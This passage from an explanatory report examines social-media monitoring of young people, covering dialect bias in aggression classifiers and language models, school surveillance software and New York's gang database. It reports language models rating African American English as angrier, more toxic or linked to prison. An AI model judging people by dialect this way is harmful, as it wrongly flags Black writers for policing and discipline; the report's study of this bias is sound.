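British police face a similar problem with drill, a style of rap that began in Chicago and became popular in London. Its lyrics often taunt rivals and describe stabbings and shootings. In 2019 London's Metropolitan Police set up Project Alpha, a unit that searches social media for gang-related material and asks platforms to remove some of it.

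In January 2022 the force asked Meta to review an Instagram clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the rapper Chinx (OS), because it might provoke retaliation. Meta decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat. Its staff removed 52 posts containing the track, and its automated systems removed the track another 112 times. Once Meta's staff had settled on one interpretation of the song, its software could remove every copy regardless of who had posted it or why.

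The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, overturned the removal in November 2022. It found that Meta did not have enough evidence of a credible threat and should have given more weight to the song's artistic nature. Boasts about violence are a convention of drill, so a violent line is weak evidence of what a rapper intends to do.

The Board also obtained police figures showing that the force asked platforms to review or remove music 286 times between June 2021 and May 2022. Every request concerned drill, and the platforms removed material in 255 cases, or 89 percent. These figures show how often platforms complied, but not how often the police were wrong. Some drill songs do mock real victims, and officers may know about a feud that a moderator has never heard of. But because that knowledge comes from outside the song, a platform needs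 to see it before judging whether the lyrics are a threat.

### What the Columbia classifier had learned

Software can make mistakes that no human reader would. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, rebuilt the 2018 Columbia classifier from its code and data to see which words its decisions depended on. They hid one word at a time and measured how much the post's aggression score fell:

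influence of a word = score of the full post − score with that word hidden

The classifier labelled 419 posts as aggressive. As the researchers expected, curses and words such as "dead" often had the most influence on the label. But the most influential word was "a" in 15 posts and "on" in 24. Counting similar words such as "into" and "of", the researchers estimated that the classifier relied heavily on words with no aggressive meaning in more than a tenth of these posts. It had few aggressive examples to learn from, so it probably treated chance differences in wording as signs of aggression.

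The researchers then added one of these words to existing posts, using a language model to find the most natural position for it, and kept the 800 altered posts that sounded most natural. The table shows how many of the 800 changed from non-aggressive to aggressive, averaged over repeated runs and rounded. The 2016 model is an earlier, simpler model from Columbia. The last two columns show results for the researchers' new model, without and with extra training from experts.

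| Added word | 2016 model | 2018 classifier | New model | New model with expert training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 121 | 36 | 40 | 23 |
| a | 44 | 27 | 16 | 14 |
| into | 118 | 22 | 27 | 10 |
| of | 37 | 19 | 13 | 11 |
| da | 37 | 9 | 22 | 12 |
| that | 74 | 8 | 13 | 9 |

In a sample of 18 altered posts, experts called seven natural, eight reasonable but awkward and three nonsensical. They called 14 of 18 real posts natural. But awkward grammar is not a sign of aggression, and a tool for reading teenagers' posts has to handle it.

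Deleting "a" and "on" from every post would have fixed only the errors that the researchers already knew about. Instead, they asked experts to highlight the fewest words that made each post aggressive, and used these highlights to train the new model. This model has an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight according to how much it should count. The weights add up to 1. If the experts highlighted *d* words, the ideal weight was 1/*d* for each of them and 0 for every other word. Training then reduced two kinds of error together:

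total error = error in the label + 4 × distance between the model's weights and the ideal weights

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. A model could therefore no longer do well in training if it relied on the wrong words to reach the right label.

With this training, the word that most influenced the model was one the experts had highlighted in 69 percent of the posts tested, compared with 54 percent for the 2018 classifier. The overall score, which averages the F1 scores for aggression, loss and other posts, rose only from 69.4 to 69.8, so the two models would look almost equally good on that score alone. The highlights probably helped more than this comparison suggests, because the new model without them matched the experts' highlights in only 50 percent of posts and had an overall score of 68.0. Even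 with the highlights, adding "da" or "that" caused slightly more false alarms than it had in the 2018 classifier.

Highlighting also has a basic limit, because a post can be aggressive without containing an aggressive word. In one example, a man complained that people who demanded his friends' release from jail never sent them any money. The experts considered this aggressive because he was calling those people hypocrites, though no single word expressed that. Experts could say whether they had needed outside information, such as earlier posts or news reports, for 181 of the aggressive posts. They had needed it for 107, or 59 percent, so a screenshot of one message would often not be enough to judge it.

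The experts also contested 39 of the 329 aggression labels, or 12 percent, even though the original annotators had agreed almost perfectly. One disputed post cursed the state and the police and included both a middle-finger emoji and a sad face. Someone close to the writer had just been arrested on a drug charge, so the experts thought the post was mainly about loss. Zhong and his co-authors kept the old labels so that they could compare the models fairly, which meant that a model that labeled this post as loss would have been marked wrong.

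### Why general dialect data did not help

Chang and colleagues trained the word vectors in their classifier on more African American English, an obvious remedy for misread dialect, but this did not help. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for vectors from different sources.

| Source of the word vectors | Aggression | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 27.9 | 60.5 |
| African American English tweets | 27.3 | 61.2 |
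| Tweets from the same part of Chicago | 31.3 | 62.5 |
| Random numbers | 29.3 | 62.9 |
| General Twitter posts | 29.0 | 63.0 |
| Posts from Barnes's wider network | 37.9 | 67.2 |

A likely reason for these results is local usage, such as writing about "smoking" a dead rival as an insult. Vectors built from other people's tweets start the classifier with a word's usual meaning, which training on a few thousand labelled posts then has to correct, while random vectors carry no misleading meaning. The amount of text does not explain the results, because the African American English collection was slightly larger than the one from Barnes's network.

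Frey and colleagues had a similar experience with a simpler tool, a program that identifies nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. On the Chicago posts, a standard version for Twitter was right 81.5 percent of the time, while one the team built with the experts' help was right 89.8 percent.

Even the best word vectors could not help the classifier interpret some posts. It treated each hashtag as one word, so a hashtag calling for a particular friend's release from jail looked like a rare word with no meaning. Current language models can split such a hashtag into words and recognize far more slang. But they cannot have learned the name of someone who died last week from their training, so a person or other posts would have to supply it.

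### Dialect as a sign of gang violence

Software can also learn to treat dialect as a warning sign. Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023), in *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications*, built a classifier to find people affected by gang violence in Chicago so that counsellors and mediators could offer them help. They avoided trying to identify gang members, partly because of one Twitter profile. It used the word "gang", mentioned the Bloods, a well-known gang, in a caption, and showed someone with stacks of money. But the Bloods were not on a list of gangs in the area where the user seemed to live. The user also wrote in other captions about how much they wanted to see the person in the pictures again, so the pictures may not have shown the user.

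The researchers' positive examples were several thousand tweets by or involving Barnes, another murdered Chicago teenager, Lamanta Reese, and the people who mentioned them most. The negative examples were about 48,000 random tweets from Chicago. The researchers first tested a simple rule that flagged any tweet containing a word from a list associated with aggression or loss. Only 3 to 17 percent of the flagged tweets came from the affected group, depending on the test, which is unsurprising because the list included "day", "up", "bro" and "man". About half of the flags from the researchers' preferred classifier were correct when they tested it on people whose tweets were not in its training data.

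They then checked which words mattered most to a related model and how often those words appeared in 1.1 million tweets likely to be in African American English. The most important words tended to be among the most common in those tweets. Many of the affected people wrote in African American English, while the random tweets came from all over Chicago. This may explain the result, because a model could separate the two groups fairly well by recognising the dialect. A better comparison group would have been Black Chicagoans with no connection to a shooting.

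This check suggests bias but does not prove it, because words such as "like" are common in most kinds of English and Murthy and colleagues did not compare false-alarm rates across dialects. The risk is still serious. A tool with this flaw would single out Black people because of how they write, even if its user only wanted to offer counselling.

### From toxicity filters to covert prejudice

Researchers first documented this kind of bias in filters for hate speech and insults. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, traces much of it to the people who label the training data. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told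 which dialect it was probably in. That same year, Thomas Davidson and two colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A company that treats annotators' answers as correct can therefore build prejudice into a filter without intending to.

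Large language models can also be biased against dialect speakers in less visible ways. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard English without mentioning anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. The models gave much more favourable answers when asked directly about Black people, so a company that tested only for openly racist statements could have missed the bias. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) found covert bias in judgments about housing and extended the tests to Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin.

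### Tests of recent models

The broadest recent test, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), covered 19 language models from nine organisations, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages that expressed frustration or confronted someone, each in standard English and in African American English. Between January and March 2026, the models judged, yes or no, whether each message was angry or toxic.

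All 19 models called the African American English versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant in nine of them. Eighteen of the 19 also called these versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 points. Both versions of each message had the same content, so the difference came from the dialect. This matters for monitoring because someone looking for threats would want software to examine this kind of tense message.

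Changing a name had much less effect than changing the dialect. In a separate test, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to call a person aggressive if they had a name common among Black Americans, but the average gap was only about 1 point and was significant in just one model. Törnberg suggested that developers may have concentrated on the biases that are easiest to check for. A school that tested a product by swapping names might therefore wrongly conclude that it was fair.

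Some models did much worse than the average. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick linked writers to prison in 22 percent of its answers when their short personal introductions were in African American English, and never when the introductions were in standard English.

Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying nine grammatical features, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be", to standard sentences. Teenagers mix dialect, slang and standard English less predictably. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) points out that most research on this bias has used artificial or tightly constrained text, and uses recorded interviews instead.

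Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. Annotators labelled the emotions in 875 of them, and only Black annotators who spoke the dialect decided the correct labels for tweets with many features of African American English. Among tweets that were not angry, SpanEmo, a widely used program for detecting emotion, wrongly found anger in 60 percent of those with many dialect features and 25 percent of the others. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often for the dialect tweets as for the others. It was also four times as likely to miss joy in the dialect tweets.

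As in Chicago, the insiders, here Black annotators, found more anger than the outsiders did, but the two groups also differed over which tweets were angry. The outsiders and the models gave more weight to swear words and to the reclaimed form of a racial slur, which insiders often took as ordinary or friendly. Software can therefore flag friends who are joking with each other and miss an insult that contains no swearing.

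The study may have made the numbers look worse by counting an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score of just 0.05 out of 1, which makes false alarms more likely in any dialect. Its measure of African American English also included profanity, so part of the gap may reflect swearing rather than dialect. Only three insiders labeled the dialect tweets. The 60 percent figure is also for anger, not threats, so a school cannot use it to estimate how many false threat alerts to expect.

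Even a much smaller gap would matter when threats are rare. In the earlier example, 0.5 percent of posts were aggressive, and the software caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless posts, so about 31 percent of alerts were right. If the same software wrongly flagged 2 percent of another group's harmless posts, only about 18 percent of alerts about that group would be right, even if both groups wrote aggressive posts equally often.

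### Errors in both directions

Bias can make software miss harmful messages as well as flag harmless ones. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that check requests to image generators. They used a language model to translate requests into five dialects, including African American English and Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans. NSFW-T, a small open filter, wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English. But it flagged fewer harmless requests in Jamaican English than in standard English, so unfamiliar dialects do not always cause more false alarms.

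OpenAI's moderation tool rarely flagged harmless requests in standard English. It caught 30 percent of harmful requests in standard English and about 27 percent of those in African American English. If a school's software had the same weakness, it would protect Black pupils slightly less from threats written by their friends and classmates. Supporters of monitoring therefore have as much reason as critics worried about false alarms to care how well the software handles dialect.

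Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters reacted to any unusual text. They added random typing errors to standard English until it differed from the original about as much as the dialect versions did. The errors did not produce the same pattern, which suggests the filters responded to features of the dialects themselves.

Some apparent bias comes from the choice of test examples. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined how language models detect hate speech about different groups. GLM, a Chinese model, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6 percent of those about any other group. When only the group changed and the sentences stayed the same, GLM's rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test did not include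 for every group. The smaller gap is a fairer measure of how the model responds to a group's name, but it understates the problem for a Black teenager who uses a reclaimed slur with friends, because the software would still flag the post.

### How far better training can help

Companies can reduce at least some of these errors. Kim and colleagues retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on equal amounts of standard English and each of the five dialects, without using more training data overall, and the gap disappeared. Most of the benefit came from including more dialect examples, and a more complicated training method added little. They warned that developers may struggle to find enough real examples in less common dialects. Their own examples were machine translations, so it is unclear how well the method would work on teenagers' posts.

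More diverse training does not always help this much. Dorn and her co-authors also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on oral histories, folk tales and community publications. It wrongly found anger 2.6 times as often in tweets with many dialect features, slightly better than the original model's 2.8. General knowledge of a culture may not be enough if the training doesn't cover the specific judgment the software has to make.

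Balanced training can teach software that "he be working" is ordinary grammar, but not which gang a hand sign insults or whose funeral took place yesterday, so some posts will still need a reader from the community. Software might help to find those posts. In Patton and colleagues' comparison of students and experts, a simple model trained on only 50 posts to predict where the two groups would disagree reached an F1 score of about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for a baseline that used only how often they disagreed. An organisation could send the posts the model picked out to local experts and the rest to other staff. But the model needed people to mark guns, hand gestures and other objects in every image first, and it would still miss some of the posts that outsiders misunderstand.

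## Does monitoring extend policing?

A misread post does the most harm when it reaches someone who can arrest the writer. Police leaders say monitoring makes policing more narrowly targeted than it was under stop-and-frisk. Critics say it lets police see into classrooms, bedrooms and friendships that patrols never reached, and that what officers find there affects how they treat young people on the street. The critics are right that monitoring extends police reach, but it is harder to establish how much the resulting labels affect people's treatment, partly because New York's police have rarely told people they were on a list.

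### Routes from a post to the police

Some monitoring exists to inform the police. Other monitoring has a different purpose, such as preventing suicide, but the police later receive the messages it collects. Using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for is called function creep.

Monitoring extends policing most directly when a police unit reads posts itself. New York's Social Media Analysis and Research Team looks for material related to open investigations, saves it as evidence and watches for patterns in bullying and gang activity. According to *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (OIG-NYPD, 2023), a report by the city's inspector general for the police, the team also passes on what it learns about gang membership to the staff who maintain the gang database, and patrol officers use its findings as intelligence. The city set up the team to give police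 this access, but the purpose can still widen. For example, an officer who opens a teenager's page because of bullying might find a name to add to the gang database.

The choice of search terms also determines whose posts a scan picks up. Between 2014 and 2016, Boston's police used a program called Geofeedia to search public posts. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts reported in 2018 that the department's keywords had included "#BlackLivesMatter", "#MuslimLivesMatter" and "ummah", an Arabic word for the Muslim community. None of these terms is a sign of violence, and a Muslim resident could turn up in a police search just for using an ordinary religious word.

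Companies also monitor social media posts and sell police the results. Dataminr, which had special access to Twitter's stream of posts, sold alerts to police about breaking events such as fires and shootings. The Intercept reported in 2020 that the company had also alerted police to posts about the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. A service for emergencies had become a way to follow demonstrators. Twitter forbade using its data for surveillance, and Dataminr denied that its alerts were surveillance.

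A platform can report a user without a request from police, as Snapchat did when it reported the Florida girl's joke about school shootings to the FBI. The company was looking for threats and reported what it took to be one, so this was not function creep. But the girl had little reason to expect the report. Her lawyer, Shahar Pasch, told Lurye that students who think they are chatting privately with friends often do not realise they are under constant surveillance.

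Monitoring of chatbot conversations can also lead to police referrals. In August 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that human reviewers check conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm at that time. A month later it said that if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, it would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. This monitoring can't be justified on the grounds that a teenager's rivals can already read the same words, because a conversation with a chatbot has no audience.

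### From a school alert to an officer

Schools buy monitoring software mainly to find pupils who need help, so police involvement often conflicts with the software's stated purpose. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the aim is to intervene before a problem reaches law enforcement. From the company's point of view, the arrest of the 13-year-old in Tennessee over her joke in 2023 was function creep. But state legislators had required schools to report such threats to the police.

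The arrest also affected the girl long after the alert. Officers interrogated her, according to the family's lawsuit, and she did not know why her parents were not there. "I thought you hated me," she later told her mother. Two years later, she was still terrified of running into one of the school officers who had arrested her.

Officers in Polk County, Florida, told the school board in public meetings that the district's school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. That is about one for every seven alerts, or 18 a year in a district of more than 100,000 students. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require an examination if a person poses a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, said many children remember the experience as traumatic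 and damaging. Critics also say offhand remarks often trigger these interventions, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office*.

The Polk figures do not show how many of the 72 were in danger. If some were about to kill themselves, a frightening examination may have been a much smaller harm. Judging the programme would require knowing what the doctors concluded and whether a counsellor could have handled any of the cases without force.

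In Lawrence, Kansas, some false alarms went no further than the school. Homework caused more than 200 false alarms in ten months. Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in one photography class's work, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". These mistakes were intrusive, but the students were not jailed. The same product can lead to a conversation or an arrest, depending on what a student writes and what the law and the district require in response.

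Elizabeth Laird, a director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Lurye that monitoring "has routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives". In a survey her organisation published in 2022, more than four in ten teachers at schools with monitoring said that police had contacted at least one pupil because of it. A single case could lead every teacher in a large school to answer yes, so the survey is evidence that many schools have had such a case, but weak evidence of how often this happens to pupils.

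No national figures exist on the race of pupils flagged by school software. In the same survey, Black and Hispanic pupils were more likely than white pupils to report that they or someone they knew had got into trouble because of monitoring, but these reports include hearsay as well as direct experience. The most reliable count is still from Chicago, where most pupils referred through social media were Black.

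The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had used pupils' grades, attendance and histories of abuse, rather than their posts, to list about 420 who it thought might become criminals. The office said it used the list to offer mentoring and other help. Schools had collected the grades to teach children, and welfare workers had recorded the abuse to protect them, so this was a clear case of function creep. Having been abused could count towards a child being identified as a likely criminal. If police had similar access to the risk scores that some monitoring companies now produce, they could add them to such a list.

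### How a post becomes a gang entry

New York's gang database provides the best public record of what police do with young people's posts. The Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD examined the files of 494 people whom police had added between 2018 and 2022. In several cases, officers had treated certain emojis alone as an admission of gang membership, and had done the same with photographs of someone with known gang members. In other files, officers cited a person's entire Facebook, Instagram or Snapchat account without identifying a post.

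Until October 2023, police could also combine two weaker criteria, and some officers counted being Facebook friends with an alleged member as association. A department representative told the inspector general that writing "Happy Birthday" on a member's page could count too. Only 30 percent of the files that relied on association named a particular gang member.

Officers had designated entire housing developments and people's home addresses as gang locations for the location criterion. Two children were on the list partly because they spent time at the developments where they lived.

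The same behaviour could also count for more if it was posted online. OIG-NYPD observed that making a gang's hand sign in front of an officer in the street would probably not be enough for an entry, but a posted photograph of the gesture could satisfy two criteria, one for hand signs and one for social media. In such a case, monitoring helped police notice gang members and also made the gesture sufficient evidence for an entry.

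These findings support much of what the database's opponents say. The Legal Aid Society, one of the organisations suing the city, says that using a certain emoji, sending a birthday message or liking a photo can lead to a gang label. The inspector general confirmed the point about emojis. Police needed a second criterion to list someone over a birthday message that showed only association, although the plaintiffs argue that some greetings could count as an admission of gang membership by themselves. The city's reports do not mention anyone listed for liking a photo.

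After the department dropped the weaker criteria, the New York City Department of Investigation (2025), in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD ("OIG-NYPD") Reviews NYPD's Response*, examined the files of 148 people added over the following months:

| Basis for the entry | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts alone | 97 | 66% |
| Social media posts and sources | 7 | 5% |
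| Two sources | 31 | 21% |
| Admission to an officer | 13 | 9% |

Posts therefore played a part in seven of every ten new entries. The evidence was better than before because officers had attached images or links to every entry based on posts and generally explained their reasoning in more detail. But the images in the files were too small for the inspector general's staff to judge for themselves whether the posts really admitted gang membership. They could read officers' descriptions of the posts, but these would probably have repeated any mistake a detective made, such as taking a lyric or a friendly greeting for an admission.

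### Who is on the list

The racial make-up of the list barely changed between the two investigations, even though the list became shorter.

| | December 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | 16,141 | 13,989 |
| Black | 11,221 (70%) | 9,860 (70%) |
| Hispanic | 4,729 (29%) | 3,949 (28%) |
| White | 104 (0.6%) | 82 (0.6%) |
| Added before they turned 18 | 1,689 (10%) | 1,576 (11%) |

By October 2025 the list had shrunk to 8,563 people. Opponents are right that 99 percent of the people on it are Black or Hispanic, compared with roughly half of the city's population.

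Police had added 1,689 of the people on the 2022 list when they were minors: 869 at age 17, 528 at 16, 217 at 15, 62 at 14 and 13 at 13. Police had also listed five 12-year-olds and two 11-year-olds, but had since deactivated their entries.

People newly added to the list are considerably younger than those on it as a whole. The 148 files covered every minor added over about eight and a half months and every adult added over about six. That is roughly nine minors and 11 adults a month, so nearly half of the people added were children. Police had not told any of the children's parents, although department policy by then required it unless doing so would compromise an investigation.

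### What happens during a stop

All of the NYPD's roughly 33,000 uniformed officers can search for a person's name and see which gang the department's database links them to, and about 10,000 can open the underlying files. The department told OIG-NYPD that the gang label can inform an officer about someone's "motive, dangerousness, or potential involvement in nearby incidents". A post that led a detective to label someone can therefore affect how a patrol officer handles a traffic stop years later.

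The three Black men who are suing the city say this has happened to them. FindLaw's *Plaintiffs 1-3 v. The City of New York*, the text of a federal ruling that let most of the case proceed, summarises their accounts under pseudonyms. Adam Anderson says police arrested him for jaywalking in September 2023 and held him for about five hours while gang detectives questioned him about other matters. The charge was dismissed.

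Chris Cooper says that in 2017 officers stopped a car in which he was a passenger, looked up his name and found him in the database. They then searched his pockets but not the driver's, found a pocketknife and kept him in custody for 12 hours. That charge was also dismissed. Bryan Bradley says that in June 2024 he pulled over to let a police car pass, and the officers arrested him after complaining that he had not signalled properly, leaving his newborn daughter and her mother on the sidewalk.

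The Legal Defense Fund's *Civil Rights and Legal Organizations File Lawsuit* (2025) presents such treatment as common and says police frequently stop people on the list for minor offences and question them for hours. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true, and at this stage of a lawsuit a judge has to assume that they are.

The city's own investigation, by OIG-NYPD, confirmed that officers see gang labels but found no evidence that being listed had harmed anyone. OIG-NYPD suggested that being listed might do no harm, or that the gang information police keep outside the database, rather than the listing, might affect how officers treat someone. It also noted that the department had not told people they were listed, so few could have connected the label with anything that happened to them. The investigators did not follow listed people over time, which they would have needed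 to do to measure the effect.

S.T.O.P. condemned the finding, citing what it called the well-documented racism of the database's enforcement. A racial disparity does not prove that the database changed how officers behaved, but the police also cannot treat the finding as evidence that the database did no harm, because nobody ran the test that could have detected it.

Bradley's account illustrates the problem of separate records. Police had moved him to the database's inactive list in 2023 or 2024, and officers' searches do not show inactive labels. If officers still singled him out in June 2024, they may have known him from elsewhere. In 2019 a relative saw his picture on a board of alleged gang members outside the local police station. Abolishing the database would not by itself remove such pictures or change what officers remember.

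Cooper's account is also consistent with the department's statement that a listing is not grounds for a stop, because the officers looked him up after they had stopped the car. In a case like his, the label may affect whom officers search and how long they hold someone, even if it plays no part in the decision to stop the car.

### Charges, bail and deportation

Prosecutors told OIG-NYPD that being in the database does not determine the charges they bring or the pleas they offer. Gang membership is not a crime in New York, and a database entry is not admissible evidence at trial. Several prosecutors' offices said they mostly collect their own information on gangs and would check a police label before relying on it.

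Two people on the list gave a different account. One said prosecutors had pressed them for information about gangs during plea negotiations. The other was detained in a mass arrest, spent more than 18 months in jail before most of the serious charges were dropped, and finally pleaded guilty to a marijuana offence. The investigators confirmed that both were in the database but did not determine whether this had influenced their cases.

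Advocates also feared that a gang label would lead to higher bail. The inspector general's report does not count bail decisions, so it cannot settle whether this happened. A prosecutor can also call someone a gang member without using the database, as one did at Jelani Henry's first hearing in 2012, the year before the department began using the database. The danger at a bail hearing is therefore the accusation itself, whatever its source, and a judge may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

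The plaintiffs allege that the police share gang labels with the FBI and with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that deports people. The department's policy forbids sharing database information with ICE, and the department told the inspector general that it knew of no outside agency that had requested or received any. But the ban does not cover gang information the department holds outside the database, and even the revised policy does not name the agencies that may receive database information. The public record therefore neither proves nor rules out the allegation.

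Gang lists have affected immigration cases in other cities. In *Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), which OIG-NYPD cites, a federal appeals court overturned the rejection of a young Salvadoran's asylum claim because immigration officials had relied on unreliable records from Boston's gang database. He could challenge those records only because the government used them openly against him.

### How records can direct the next search

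Brooklyn Defender Services' *Abolishing the Gang Database and Prohibiting the Establishment of a Successor Database* calls New York's gang database "a self-fulfilling cycle". It argues that a gang label pushes young people into the legal system and then ensures that police keep watching them. Arithmetic shows how such a cycle could work even if every officer read every post correctly.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 teenagers, 2 percent post something during the year that police would flag. If police watch 800 accounts in the first group and 100 in the second, they will record on average 16 people in the first and two in the second. The first group will look eight times as dangerous, even though both groups post such material at the same rate.

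If police then divide the next year's 900 places in proportion to those records, the first group gets 16/18 of them, or 800, and the second gets 100. That year's records again come out at 16 to 2. However many times police repeat this, each year's records will seem to confirm that they are watching the right people.

If the groups really do differ, the general rule is:

next year's ratio of accounts watched = this year's ratio × (rate in the first group ÷ rate in the second)

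The table applies the rule to three cases. Each cell gives the rounded number of accounts watched in the first group, then in the second.

| True rates in the two groups | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 800, 100 | 800, 100 | 800, 100 | 800, 100 |
| 2% and 4% | 800, 100 | 720, 180 | 600, 300 | 450, 450 |
| 3% and 2% | 800, 100 | 831, 69 | 853, 47 | 868, 32 |

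When the second group is twice as likely to post something flaggable, police still watch it less than the first group for three years. When the first group is only one and a half times as likely, the first year's records are 24 to 2, which makes that group look 12 times as likely, and police then watch it even more closely. Records can therefore exaggerate a real difference between the groups as well as show one that doesn't exist.

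Police could avoid this mistake by dividing the number of people flagged by the number of accounts watched. In the original example, 16 out of 800 and 2 out of 100 are both 2 percent. But this works only if police count the accounts they look at and choose them the same way in both groups. Even then, they would know little about the less-watched group, because two flagged accounts out of 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

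New York's database has had features that could produce such a cycle. OIG-NYPD warned that under the old association criterion, adding one person could make that person's friends eligible too. Police contact was also the main reason for keeping people on the list, accounting for more than 90 percent of the renewals in OIG-NYPD's sample. If being listed led to more arrests, those arrests could help keep a person on the list.

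The 2023 rules weakened both mechanisms. Association no longer counts, and police can now renew an entry only if the person is in custody, on parole or on probation, or if police have arrested them for violence, a weapon or another crime that helped the gang, so an arrest for jaywalking should not be enough. According to the New York City Department of Investigation, in September 2025 the police department reviewed 3,846 entries that it had failed to queue for review on time, and removed 3,478 of them, or 90 percent. If being labeled reliably led to the arrests needed for renewal, far more of these people would have stayed on the list. But until that review, officers searching for any of the 3,478 people could still see a gang label that should have expired.

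### Does the disparity follow the violence?

The police have a serious reply to the charge of bias. They told OIG-NYPD that the database covers violent street gangs, and that most perpetrators and victims of violent street crime in New York are Black or Hispanic. If shootings are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, an accurate list of the groups involved would be concentrated there too. Young people there would also have more reason to post about guns, rivals and dead friends.

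Arrest records partly support this explanation. In 2018 Dermot Shea, then chief of detectives, told the City Council that 90 percent of the people listed had at least one felony arrest and half had been arrested for robbery. Those figures suggest that officers were not choosing names at random from Facebook. But an arrest does not prove gang membership, and heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests. The inspector general also reviewed the files of 19 children whom police had listed at 13 or 14. Sixteen of the files referred to sealed arrests, and New York courts commonly seal an arrest when the case ends without a conviction.

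According to the lawsuit, the department has acknowledged that it does not enter everyone who meets its criteria, and critics object that it leaves out white groups. Focusing on street gangs may be a reasonable way to concentrate on shootings, but that choice also creates some of the racial disparity before officers read any posts.

A neighbourhood may have more violence than others and still be watched more than that violence justifies. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how many accounts officers looked at in each neighbourhood and to read a random sample of accounts from every neighbourhood by the same rules. They could then compare the police list with hospital records of gunshot wounds, which do not depend on whose posts police read. They could also check whether people listed because of posts alone were later involved in shootings as often as people listed on other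 evidence.

In January 2026 the NYPD (2026) agreed to publish how many entries it adds, renews and removes each year. Those totals will not show how many accounts officers read or where the account holders live.

The department already has records that could show how a label affects police stops. A contractor's coding error disrupted the review dates of 1,959 people in the database. Researchers could compare people whose labels expired on time with similar people whose labels remained visible only because of the error, measuring how often police stopped, searched and arrested each group. If officers treated the second group more harshly, the label itself would be the likely cause.

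## Does monitoring reduce violence, and at what cost?

Closer police attention might be justified if monitoring saved lives. The best evidence comes from Connect and Redirect to Respect, the programme that searched Chicago students' public posts between 2015 and 2018. Fewer students from participating high schools were shot than from similar schools without the programme, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The programme also gave students support, so even if the difference was real, the searches may have contributed little to it. There is even less evidence that scanning school accounts prevents violence or suicide.

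### How researchers tested the Chicago programme

WTTW reported that the programme was part of a $2.2 million federal grant. Analysts looked for students who were provoking conflicts, showing weapons or signalling gang ties. School staff or the police gang unit then met with those students. Support could then include a place in a group programme such as Becoming a Man.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab's evaluation, *Connect & Redirect to Respect* (2019), compared whole schools because calming one dispute might also protect students who never had a meeting. In the first year, the district picked nine schools it considered high-need. The researchers identified 23 more, chose seven at random to receive the programme and used the other 16 for comparison. Over the next two years, they randomly divided another 15 high schools between the two groups.

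Elementary schools produced few cases, so the analysis covered only high schools, with nearly 45,000 students. It included every student who had started at a programme school, whether or not an analyst had looked at their posts. The table shows the results by the number of years since the programme began. Percentages compare programme schools with comparison schools, and p-values are in brackets.

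| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting victims per 1,000, programme schools | 2.5 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Shooting victims per 1,000, comparison schools | 2.9 | 8.3 (0.13) | 17.0 (0.14) |
| Out-of-school suspensions | −27% (0.196) | −58% (0.016) | −42% (0.078) |
| Misconduct incidents | −48% (0.091) | −44% (0.150) | −25% (0.171) |
| Students ever arrested | +1% (0.873) | +4% (0.674) | +4% (0.493) |
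| Days attended | +2.7 (0.067) | +4.3 (0.030) | +5.6 (0.089) |

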